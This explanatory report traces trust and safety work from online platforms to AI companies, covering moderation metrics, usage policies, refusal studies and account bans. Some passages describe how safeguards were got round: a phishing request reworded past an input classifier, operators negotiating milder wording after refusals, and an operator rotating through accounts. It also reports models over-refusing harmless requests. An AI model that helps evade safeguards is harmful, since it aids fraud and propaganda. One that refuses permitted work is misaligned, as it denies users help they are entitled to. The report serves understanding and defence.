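# Trust and safety practice: from online platforms to AI companies

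## How trust and safety work took shape on online platforms

Trust and safety is the work of setting and enforcing rules against harmful or illegal content and conduct on a company's service. Marketplaces need it to deal with fraudulent sellers, dating apps with harassment, and social networks with problems ranging from spam to images of child abuse. Online platforms developed this work over roughly three decades, and AI companies have since hired people from the field and adopted its methods.

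Content moderation is the part of this work that involves deciding whether to leave a piece of content up, label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. Trust and safety also includes people who tackle financial fraud, process police requests and write software to automate the rules, as Cai, Macgillivray and colleagues pointed out in *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety* (2020). Shulruff and Menking write in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026) that most trust and safety professionals are not content moderators. Their definition of professionals covers people whom technology companies employ directly, so it probably excludes the many reviewers who work for outside contractors.

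### From bulletin boards to departments

Trust and safety work existed before it had that name. In Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast conversation, David Sullivan traced it to the bulletin boards of the 1980s and 1990s, where it was "artisanal". Network administrators and volunteers did much of it. The textbook chapter *Spam and Online Fraud* describes spam as in many ways the original trust and safety problem and attributes many later methods to the fight against it.

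The term "trust and safety" came from online commerce. In its *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's membership body, dates the term to between 1999 and 2010 and counts the auction site eBay among the first to use it. Sullivan explained in an interview with Tews (2026), *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, that "trust" there meant whether a buyer could rely on what the site showed about a seller.

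Accounts differ on why companies took on this work themselves. Sullivan considers it part of the business, because anyone who hosts what users write and do will end up hosting something harmful or illegal and will need a way to deal with it. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, studied eBay between 1995 and 2007 and concluded that, as the company grew out of its start-up years, corporate pressures led it to give up early enthusiasts' hope that online communities would govern themselves. Both can be right, since the need for someone to deal with abuse does not mean that a company department must do it. The law also pushed companies to take on the work. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 required them to set up formal procedures for copyright complaints (Blackwell, 2025, *Content Moderation Futures*).

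Content moderation at Facebook grew quickly. In 2010 Dave Willner, who later worked on trust and safety at OpenAI, and about a dozen colleagues used a one-page checklist of forbidden material to delete posts by hand, including nudity and celebrations of Hitler. They were not keeping up. Willner began to draft "community standards", which grew to hundreds of pages that thousands of moderators enforced, most of them employed by outside vendors, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*. Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since reported a combined safety and security staff of 40,000, and TSPA estimates that more than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide.

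A large department divides the labour. In TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*, a policy team writes the rules and an operations team runs the daily reviewing, including training, quality checks and vendor management. Engineers build the review tools and detection models. Data scientists estimate how much abuse is on the service, other staff answer legal demands from the police, and investigators look into networks of abusive accounts and the people behind them.

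### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose someone comments under a video that members of a certain religion are vermin. The site's public rules forbid attacks on people for their faith. Reviewers can decide few cases from that rule alone, so the policy team also writes them a guideline. It covers which comparisons count as an attack, what to do when a user quotes an insult to condemn it, and how earlier borderline cases were decided.

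The comment can reach a reviewer in two ways. Another user may report it, or a classifier may pick it out. A classifier is a program that scores a message, file or account for the likelihood that it breaks a given rule. The site chooses a threshold and sends whatever scores above it for review, and a lower threshold catches more violations at the price of more innocent posts in the queue. (Where the site is confident enough in the program, it lets the program act alone.)

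A reported comment waits in a queue for review. This wait usually makes up most of the time between a report and a decision, according to TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, so platforms sort the queue by urgency and likely harm. Once a human reviewer opens the comment, the decision takes seconds. Blackwell describes reviewers who judge hundreds of items a day for low wages and must memorise complex policies that change often.

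If the reviewer finds a violation, the site removes the comment and may suspend the account. If the comment is a credible and imminent threat to someone's life, the site would also contact the police. The site tells the commenter what it has done and may also tell the person who reported the comment. The commenter can appeal to a second reviewer, who is sometimes a specialist. If the second reviewer disagrees with the first, the site reverses the decision and restores the comment. Some platforms also let the person who reported the comment appeal if the first reviewer found no violation.

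### Lighter measures, and signals that are harder to fake

Removal is the most severe action a platform can take against a post. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, describes four layers on a service such as Facebook or Instagram, each with its own standard: hosting content, ranking it in a feed, recommending it to people who did not ask for it, and selling advertising with it. The platform intervenes more readily when it promotes the content itself and when the audience is large. A post that is unpleasant but within the rules may therefore stay on its author's page, rank lower in other people's feeds and never be recommended.

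New teams tend to start at the first layer and check everything at the moment of posting. The earliest classifiers looked at words and pictures, and people learned to evade them by misspelling slurs, putting text inside images and using coded language that changed from week to week. Teams then turned to behavioural signals, which are evidence of abuse in how an account acts, such as its speed or coordination with other accounts, rather than in what it says. A misinformation classifier might mostly ignore a post's content and measure how quickly, and in what pattern, other accounts reshared it. Coordination is harder to disguise than a slur because a campaign that stops coordinating loses much of its force. The essay adds that behavioural signals have a political advantage, since a platform can more easily defend a decision about how someone spreads a message than one about the message itself.

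The essay gives no figures for its claim that behavioural signals were "far more reliable", and true stories can spread fast too. Some independent evidence supports the broader point that a platform can find abuse without reading everything. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed 13 respondents at 11 companies and organisations in 2021. All of them used user reports and metadata, which is information about a message or account rather than the message's contents. They rated user reports the most useful way to detect most kinds of abuse. The sample is small, though it includes services with billions of users.

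Child abuse imagery was the main exception. The respondents strongly agreed that automated content scanning works best against it, and the usual technique is hash matching. The platform computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. A match identifies the file as a copy of a listed image, so nobody has to interpret the picture again. Platforms also use hash matching against terrorist material and copyright infringement. The technique cannot identify new material, because it is not yet on any list, so platforms must rely on classifiers or reports to find it. Pfefferkorn's respondents agreed much less about the value of scanning for other offences against children, such as grooming, where the harm occurs in conversation and there is no known file to match.

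### Measuring whether it works

A count of removals is the easiest figure to publish, but it is hard to learn anything from it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that if removals of hate speech go up, users may be posting more of it, the company may be catching more, or it may have changed its rules. Three other measures are more informative to outsiders, and all of them require people to check a sample of content against the rules.

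Take an invented day on which users post a million items, 2,000 of which break a rule. The platform removes 1,500 items, and 1,200 of those really were violations. Its precision, the share of removed items that deserved removal, is 1,200 out of 1,500, or 80 percent. Its recall, the share of all violations that it caught, is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60 percent. The 800 violations it missed stay up. If they collect 100,000 of the day's 50 million views, then prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, is 0.2 percent. (Some companies compute prevalence over items instead of views.)

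In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy examines Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content, which roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that at least some of the extra removals were mistakes. Nobody outside Meta can work out how many, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal. TSPA similarly warns that a low overturn rate may mean that the decisions were right or that users have given up. Experts commissioned by Facebook recommended in 2019 that it publish precision and recall, but Davy reports that it still has not. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes transparency reports compulsory but mostly requires counts.

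Measuring prevalence also takes a lot of reviewing, because reviewers have to examine a random sample in which almost nothing breaks the rules. If a violation occurs once in 100,000 views, a sample of 100,000 views would contain about one example. In 2023, only Facebook, YouTube and Snap appeared to publish the measure. A low figure can be misleading, since the most common abuse, such as spam, is seldom the most serious.

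Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation data at Meta and now directs the Psychology of Technology Institute at the University of Southern California, raises the more basic objection that all three measures define harm by the company's own rules. He told Frazier and colleagues that his team could drive its numbers down partly because Meta had itself defined what it was counting. If one teenager writes "nice sweater" under another's photograph, the comment breaks no rule, and only someone who knows the history between the two can tell whether it is bullying. Similarly, much incitement consists of publicising real crimes committed by some members of a group to stir up hatred of the whole group. Iyer thinks better rules will not catch such cases. He would instead ask users directly whether someone has bullied them or sent them unwanted sexual content, then compare the answers across platforms and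 over time.

Iyer's institute runs such a survey in the United States. When Twitter claimed that more than 99 percent of the content people saw there was "healthy", the institute replied in *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"* that 23 percent of Twitter's users had, within four weeks, seen something they thought could increase hate, fear or anger between groups. The two figures are compatible because one is a share of content and the other a share of people, who each see many posts in four weeks. Surveys also have gaps. People who trade illegal images in private will not report it to a pollster, and reviewers cannot use a survey answer to identify which post to take down. The institute would not want companies to remove most of what its respondents complained about. Iyer instead proposes design changes, such as limiting how many strangers a new account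 may contact.

### A field organises itself

For years companies kept nearly all of this work private. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, list the reasons: threats against staff, worry about improper coordination between competitors, reluctance to reveal their methods to abusers, and the privacy of users. That changed in February 2018, when a dozen companies described their operations to an audience of over 200 at a conference at Santa Clara University. Eric Goldman, a law professor there, had started asking companies to speak on the record after he read a draft bill in Congress and thought the people who wrote it did not understand how internet companies moderated content. Goldman recalls in *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* that the effort took ten months and more than a hundred phone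 calls. Further conferences followed in Washington, New York and Brussels.

The people who came clearly enjoyed meeting one another, and Goldman wanted a permanent organisation. Clara Tsao, who had worked on content moderation in government, and Adelin Cai, who had presented for Pinterest at the first conference, built it during 2019. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) opened to the public in June 2020. It is a non-profit membership association, classed as a 501(c)(6) under US tax law. Its members are individual practitioners, although companies including Facebook, Google, Twitter and Airbnb backed the launch. A sister organisation, now called the Trust & Safety Foundation, does research and public education. It began with $2 million from Cognizant, one of the contractors that supply platforms with moderators. Both organisations pledged not to lobby. TSPA has since published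 a curriculum written by volunteers, including Willner, and has held a conference, TrustCon, since 2022.

Shulruff and Menking conclude that trust and safety is arguably not yet a profession, because the work requires no formal education, training or licence. They add that the line between occupation and profession has blurred, partly because of TSPA, the new glossaries and university courses. Their 47 interviewees came from political science, social work, computer science, law and other fields, and those who started early mostly fell into the job by accident. Researchers also disagree about whom trust and safety workers serve. Shulruff and Menking found them motivated by a wish to protect users, whereas an earlier study by Denyer Willis, with 64 interviews, found them focused mainly on protecting their companies. Most of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees were or had been managers or directors,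 who may judge their own motives generously.

Companies have organised separately from their staff. Axios' *Tech giants list principles for handling harmful content* (2021) reported that nine companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, launched the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership in February 2021, while US lawmakers were considering changes to platforms' legal liability. Members make five commitments. They will look for risks of abuse while developing a product, adopt rules through a process they can explain, enforce those rules, and assess and improve their methods as abuse changes. They will also publish their policies and report regularly on what they have done.

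In June 2025 these commitments became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25389, *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025). The partnership wrote the text, and a joint ISO/IEC committee adopted it. The standard lists 35 examples of good practice under the commitments, ranging from counselling for reviewers to appeals for users. It is voluntary, and a company may assess itself at one of three levels of depth, depending on its size, its number of users and how risky its features are. Because the assessment covers process, a company could do well on it while its users still encountered a lot of abuse. The standard's definition of content includes AI-generated material, but it leaves the risks of AI systems themselves to other standards.

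## Staff and usage policies move into AI companies, from 2022

In late 2022 platforms began to cut their trust and safety departments. The cuts at Twitter, which Elon Musk bought that October and later renamed X, are the best documented because Australia's online safety regulator used its legal powers to demand the figures. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, by May 2023 the company had cut 80 percent of its trust and safety engineers, 52 percent of the moderators it employed directly and 78 percent of its public policy staff. The Independent reported that trust and safety staff as a whole, including contractors, fell by 30 percent, from 4,062 to 2,849. Over the same period, the median time to respond to a user's report rose by 20 percent for tweets and 75 percent for direct messages.

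Other companies cut staff too. ABC 17 News' *'It's an especially bad time'* reported that Twitch and Microsoft laid off people who worked on responsible AI. Alphabet reportedly shrank Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, by at least a third, according to PYMNTS (2023). Layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft were still going on when the field held its annual conference in July 2025. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) blamed pressure from American conservatives, Musk's example, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which it said had turned an idealistic job into legal compliance.

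People who lost their jobs in the first wave had plenty of offers. Hsu reported in the New York Times that rival technology services, retailers, consulting firms and government contractors were approaching former staff of Twitter, Meta and the payments company Stripe. AI companies were just one option, and some of the field's best-known people joined them by other routes.

### Who moved, and whom the companies now recruit

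Dave Willner, who drafted Facebook's early rules, later built the community policy team at Airbnb, worked at the start-up Otter and then became head of trust and safety at OpenAI. In a Harvard talk that Prithvi Iyer (2024) published in full in *Transcript*, Willner described testing GPT-4 inside the company in August 2022, two months before Musk bought Twitter, so the layoffs did not prompt his move. He left OpenAI in July 2023. Ben Nimmo, who had investigated covert influence campaigns at Meta, joined OpenAI in 2024 to investigate people who misuse its models. Andrea Vallone built OpenAI's model policy team, which works out how its models should respond in sensitive situations, and moved to Anthropic in January 2026, by which time AI companies were recruiting such staff from one another.

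AI companies were also recruiting people whom a social network would seldom have needed. In March 2026 Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported on a vacancy at Anthropic and a similar one at OpenAI. Anthropic's notice, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), is for someone with a doctorate in chemistry or a related field and at least five years in weapons or explosives defence. Some of the duties would be familiar at a platform, such as reviewing traffic for violations, helping engineers build detection systems and responding to urgent cases. The policy manager would also design tests of how much the model can contribute to making a chemical weapon, and turn the results into safety requirements. Anthropic offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year, and The Jerusalem Post put the top pay for an OpenAI researcher on biological and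 chemical risks at $455,000.

Work on extremism at AI companies is closer to the older work at platforms. OpenAI advertised for an investigator with deep expertise in violent attacks and terrorist activity, to find and disrupt abuse that its automated tools miss. Anthropic advertised for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Violence & Extremism* to design automated enforcement, review flagged content and write tests of the model's behaviour, with experience in threat intelligence, policy enforcement or counterterrorism. The job combines tasks that a large platform would split between several teams. In mid-2026 Anthropic offered $285,000 to $330,000 for it, far more than the platforms' contract reviewers earned.

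### The usage policy

The new staff brought with them a familiar tool, the usage policy or acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with an AI company's models. Websites, employers and public libraries had such policies long before AI companies did. The company makes its policy binding by writing it into the terms of service or the model's licence, and can then restrict or ban a customer who breaks it.

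Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.) For each developer, he checked the terms of service, then the licence of its main model, then any separate document that either made binding. He read every policy line by line and gave each distinct prohibition its own category, keeping close to the companies' wording. This produced 127 categories and a grid showing which developers banned what.

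Of the 30 policies, 26 named misinformation or disinformation and 26 named harassment or abuse. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Fewer developers restricted political content (nine), medical advice (eight) or weapons (seven). Anthropic's policy covered 69 of the 127 categories, OpenAI's covered 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates covered six.

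A short list does not mean a permissive policy, because all 30 developers also banned anything illegal. That ban already covers child abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere. Misinformation is mostly legal, so a company that wants to forbid it has to name it. Klyman's inference that some developers worry more about politics and reputation than about harm therefore looks weak, since he based it on the fact that more policies named misinformation than child abuse material.

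Some of the differences between usage policies followed national law or commercial interest. Baidu and DeepSeek banned content that subverts state power, using wording from Chinese regulations. Sixteen developers forbade customers to use their models to build competing services. Nine of the younger companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, banned the use of their models for campaigning and lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

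Klyman found little information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that had answered an earlier transparency survey, ten gave some general information about it, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions to users. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. Enforcement is harder for developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can download the model and run it where the developer cannot see. Cloud services that offer many companies' models face conflicting rules. Amazon's service carried models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of the categories.

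Strict enforcement would have had drawbacks too. Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model forbade uses that risk injury, including the operation of "heavy machinery", a term it did not define. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands might have broken the licence. Bans on drug-related content could stop a charity from using a model to write advice for people who already use drugs.

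OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their policies since Klyman's study. Effective September 15, 2025, Anthropic replaced its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters. OpenAI kept its ban on political campaigning and lobbying in the single policy it issued for all its products on October 29, 2025. The companies' rules on professional advice were more alike. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal or medical advice without suitable involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic required businesses that offer such advice to consumers to disclose the use of AI and have a qualified professional review the advice.

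Two members of the Oversight Board, the body Meta created to review its content decisions, called AI companies' content policies "paper-thin" in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025). They counted a little over 1,000 words for OpenAI and just over three pages for Meta's AI product, compared with roughly 80 pages of community standards for Meta's social networks. They predicted that bare prohibitions on "impersonation" or "disinformation" would raise the same questions of interpretation that had lengthened the platforms' rules, which in Facebook's case had started as a single page.

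The page count leaves out much of the rule-making. Usage policies govern what users do, but AI companies also write separate documents about what the model should do. Klyman calls these model behaviour policies and notes that they usually cover more ground. For instance, a developer may train its model to be polite without forbidding users to ask for something rude. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are both public, and each is many times longer than the same company's usage policy. The extra length is less helpful to a customer who wants to know in advance whether a particular request counts as impersonation, because these documents combine specific rules with general principles and leave much to the model's judgement.

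### How a rule becomes a refusal

Suppose a company's usage policy forbids customers to impersonate a real person or organisation in order to deceive. The policy staff expand that sentence into a longer guideline, as they would for human reviewers. The guideline allows obvious parody, a speech for an actor playing Churchill, and a letter the user will sign with their own name. It forbids an email that pretends to come from a named bank's fraud team and asks for a password. The staff also have to decide how to treat a security trainer's request for that same email to teach employees to spot scams.

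The next step is to turn the guideline into training examples, each of which pairs a request with the response the company wants. The response to the bank email request declines and offers to explain how such scams work, while the response to the Churchill request is the speech itself. The permitted cases matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a model trained only on refusals might refuse any request with a real name in it. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Some developers also filter the material from which the model first learns. OpenAI, for example, filtered out some erotic content before it trained GPT-4.

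A model refuses a request when it declines to answer all or part of it. Training of this kind gives the model a tendency to refuse, but it may not refuse in exactly the cases the guideline covers. Willner recalled that ChatGPT at its launch would not give facts about sharks. OpenAI had trained it to avoid helping with violence or describing it graphically, and the refusals had spread to questions about dangerous animals.

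Companies therefore also run classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers. Say the company blocks anything that scores above 0.9, and a user asks, without mentioning passwords, for a friendly reminder from the bank with a link to click. The request scores 0.4 and passes, and the model writes a convincing notice in the bank's name. An output classifier then scores the finished text at 0.95, so the user sees an error message instead of the notice. If the same user keeps trying, the company may issue a warning or close the account.

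The user may not be able to tell which of these layers stopped the request. The company also cannot always correct a mistake by editing the policy, because the training examples and classifiers may still reflect the old wording.

### Letting a model read the policy

Willner thinks language models can shorten this chain. He argues, in the talk that Prithvi Iyer published, that moderation fails mostly because people are bad at sorting content, whatever values the rules express. Reviewers who make a thousand decisions a day cannot use a hundred-page policy, so it has to be about five or six pages long. They read the rules once, form a rough idea of them and work from that until someone corrects them. They get tired and bored, and many soon leave. Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety staff stayed about nine months on average.

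His most striking evidence comes from Facebook, where 12 full-time employees had spent a year reporting child abuse images to the US clearing house for such material. When the company asked them to sort images independently by whether they would report them, they agreed about 40 percent of the time.

Ordinary classifiers reproduce this inconsistency because they are trained on reviewers' past decisions. They also need thousands of new examples whenever a rule changes, and they produce a score without a reason. A language model can apply the written rules directly. The operator puts the whole policy into the prompt with each item, and the model returns a decision and an explanation that refers to the text. If the decision is wrong, a policy writer can change a sentence and run the same items again within minutes, far faster than retraining a workforce. Within a week or two of getting access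 to GPT-4, Willner and a few engineers had it matching his own decisions more than 90 percent of the time.

That figure is not directly comparable with the 40 percent. It measures agreement with one expert who could keep revising the instructions, while the 40 percent measures agreement among a dozen people who could not confer, and the material was probably different. A model can also be consistently wrong. Willner accepts that models make errors and have biases, but argues that a fixed set of biases is easier to study and correct than those of a workforce that changes every nine months. He says the model's explanation helps the policy writer find the sentence that caused trouble, but does not claim that it shows how the model reached its decision. He also warned that the same tools would be useful for censorship and surveillance.

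Willner considers the moral case at least as strong, because the work harms the people who do it. He compared improving moderators' conditions to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the job.

### Refusals seen from outside

Outsiders can study the results of this work without access to the companies' internal systems. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first examined the published rules of 14 American products that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. The rules were spread over 44 web pages. All 14 products forbade users to circumvent the restrictions, and 12 made users liable for what the model produced. Only seven products' rules mentioned automated filters and only five mentioned human review, mostly without technical detail.

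The researchers then found 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation of creative work such as stories and pictures. They analysed a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments, which covered six products. Users said all six blocked plainly malicious requests, such as those for pornography or hate speech, and five also blocked harmless ones. One user could not ask for a "headshot" of a person, presumably because of the word's violent meaning. Another could not get a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman but could get one of Nightwing and Starfire, also DC Comics characters. Users who asked a chatbot why it had blocked something often got a nonsensical answer. People with a grievance are more likely to post, so the sample shows what kinds of mistake occur but not how often.

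Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) measured how often models refuse in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They matched 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Of these topics, 401 came from the Pew Research Center's work on public opinion and 20 are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. Every two weeks, their system, AI Watchman, asked models to repeat each page and counted a refusal when the model explicitly declined. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. DeepSeek's model refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, but about 31 percent on the topics sensitive in China.

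Dai and colleagues read the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. Their breakdown suggests that the drop came mostly from refusals that cited the length of the page. GPT-4.1 gave that reason in about 70 percent of its refusals, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. Without those cases, both models refused a little over 1 percent of the time. Length may not have been the real reason, though, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of pages that were longer than one it had declined as too long.

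In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's image in the world rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, the same week Texas legislators passed a bill against distributing abortion pills. These percentages are based on very few pages. No topic had more than ten, and abortion had only two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

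The researchers checked the abortion result by sending some of the pages another 100 times each to GPT-4.1, which had also begun to refuse more of them. It refused "History of abortion" every time and explicitly refused the main "Abortion" page 88 times, but it never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers, so the refusals were not random noise. OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion, and the researchers could not tell whether its staff had changed a rule in response to events in Texas or the shift had another cause.

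## Enforcing the rules on AI accounts, 2024 to 2026

A refusal stops one request, but the user can reword it and try again. To stop the user, an AI company has to act against the account. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans each half-year. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The total then rose almost eightfold, to 11.4 million, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

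### Bans and appeals

Anthropic lets banned users appeal, much as online platforms do. The percentages below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
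| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Neither percentage is an error rate. As with appeals on platforms, many users with a good case may never complain, and Anthropic itself judges the complaints it receives.

The published counts are therefore compatible with either a small or a large number of mistakes. If every wrongly banned user in the first half of 2026 had appealed and won, the 42,000 overturned bans would be all the mistakes, or 0.4 percent of bans. If only one in ten had, there would have been 420,000 mistakes, or 3.7 percent. To narrow the range, someone would have to check a random sample of bans against the rules, as platforms do when they measure precision.

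The success rate of appeals tripled between the last two periods. A new detection method with more false alarms could have caused that, but so could more lenient reviewers. Anthropic doesn't break down its counts by reason, so the jump in bans is also hard to interpret. In August 2025 Anthropic gave violations of its usage policy as the ground for a ban. By January 2026 it also listed violations of its terms of service and of its policy on which countries it serves. Some of the later bans may therefore be unrelated to what the user asked the model to do.

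### Reports of child abuse material

In the second half of 2024, Anthropic also reported 421 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child abuse material. It reported 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half.

Anthropic's detection methods changed during the eightfold rise in 2025. In August 2025 it described only hash matching against known images, and by January 2026 it also listed classifiers. In the first half of 2026, however, hash matching produced 12,614 of 15,079 reports, and the classifier for new material produced only 2,018. If the split was similar in late 2025, the classifiers don't explain most of the rise, which may have come from more users uploading files or from wider use of hash matching.

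A further 193 reports concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. The three categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not account for the other 254. The total for 2026 is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and one report can cover several files. Smaller companies may soon find this kind of detection easier. In November 2026 OpenAI released a tool for detecting child abuse material, with guidance for developers, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

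### Finding the people behind the accounts

Banning one account does little to stop an organised group that has others. Platforms ran into this problem with covert influence campaigns and responded with threat intelligence. Investigators study how abusive accounts work, link those that belong together, try to identify who runs them and ban the whole cluster. They then share their findings with other companies and the authorities, and often publish the case. AI companies adopted the method and hired some of the people who had practised it, such as OpenAI's Ben Nimmo.

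Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's output). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical of misuse.

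In September 2025, a group of news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Each site looked like an independent newsroom, but its journalists did not exist. About 70 such sites shared the same hosting, which let Anthropic's investigators trace them all to a single Claude account. The investigators found signs that the work served customers with a stake in the conflict, but could not confirm who had paid for it and found no evidence that a government directed it. Anthropic banned the account and the organisation associated with it, built new detection methods based on the network's behaviour, and published a sample of the site names so that other companies could act on them.

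An AI company may see operators planning posts that a social network sees only once they are finished. Anthropic banned three accounts connected to Iranian state propaganda bodies. The users had hidden their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route traffic through another country, but they repeatedly named their institutions and their own roles in their conversations with Claude.

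However, the company sees only the part of an operation that uses its model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a cluster of accounts that promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts, and none of the articles on the institute's website came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's investigators had to look at the website itself to find that 34 of 36 sampled articles had been published elsewhere first.

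Bans also have limited reach. The institute's website kept publishing after OpenAI acted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. In Bangladesh, one person who produced fake news for livestreams rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Refusals alone would not have stopped such people either. When Claude declined some requests from the operators of an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia, they negotiated milder wording and kept building it.

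### How far an operation spread

Both companies grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined OpenAI. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories, based on where material travels:

- **Category One:** it stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it reaches either several platforms or several communities, but not both.
- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
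- **Category Four:** mainstream media pick it up.
- **Category Five:** celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Category Six:** it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Investigators rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve, so Nimmo wanted a measure they could apply at once from public evidence. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that most of the operations OpenAI has tracked rated a One or a Two on his scale. OpenAI put the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Three.

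In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that went further. A Russian group secretly ran a research centre in Latin America, apparently without its local employees' knowledge, and spread stories that damaged Ukraine's reputation. The group's fakes drew fact-checks and official denials, and OpenAI rated the operation a Five, the first it had rated that high. The other operation, from Iran, placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets under seven invented bylines. OpenAI rated the articles a Four and the group's social media comments a Two.

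A high rating does not mean that anyone changed their mind. Johnson notes that the Iranian articles often attracted few comments or reactions. Operators' own accounts of their success are no better as evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Russian group taking credit, in the group's internal reports, for events it had nothing to do with.

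The scale also leaves room for judgement. Anthropic gave the Malaysian service a Two because it found no sign that the material had reached genuine communities. It gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three, although it had no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried the videos. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits for others. The Malaysian service, for example, fabricated dossiers against an opposition politician, which could do serious harm even if only a few officials read them.

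### What 832 banned accounts can tell

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic investigators Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and found that 560 of the accounts, or 67 percent, had used Claude to develop malicious software.

That percentage applies only to the 832 banned accounts in the study, all of which had broken the rules on cyber misuse. The researchers selected them because enough was known about their activities to classify them. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025 alone, so the study covers a tiny and unusual fraction of banned accounts.

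The researchers also gave each account a risk score, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

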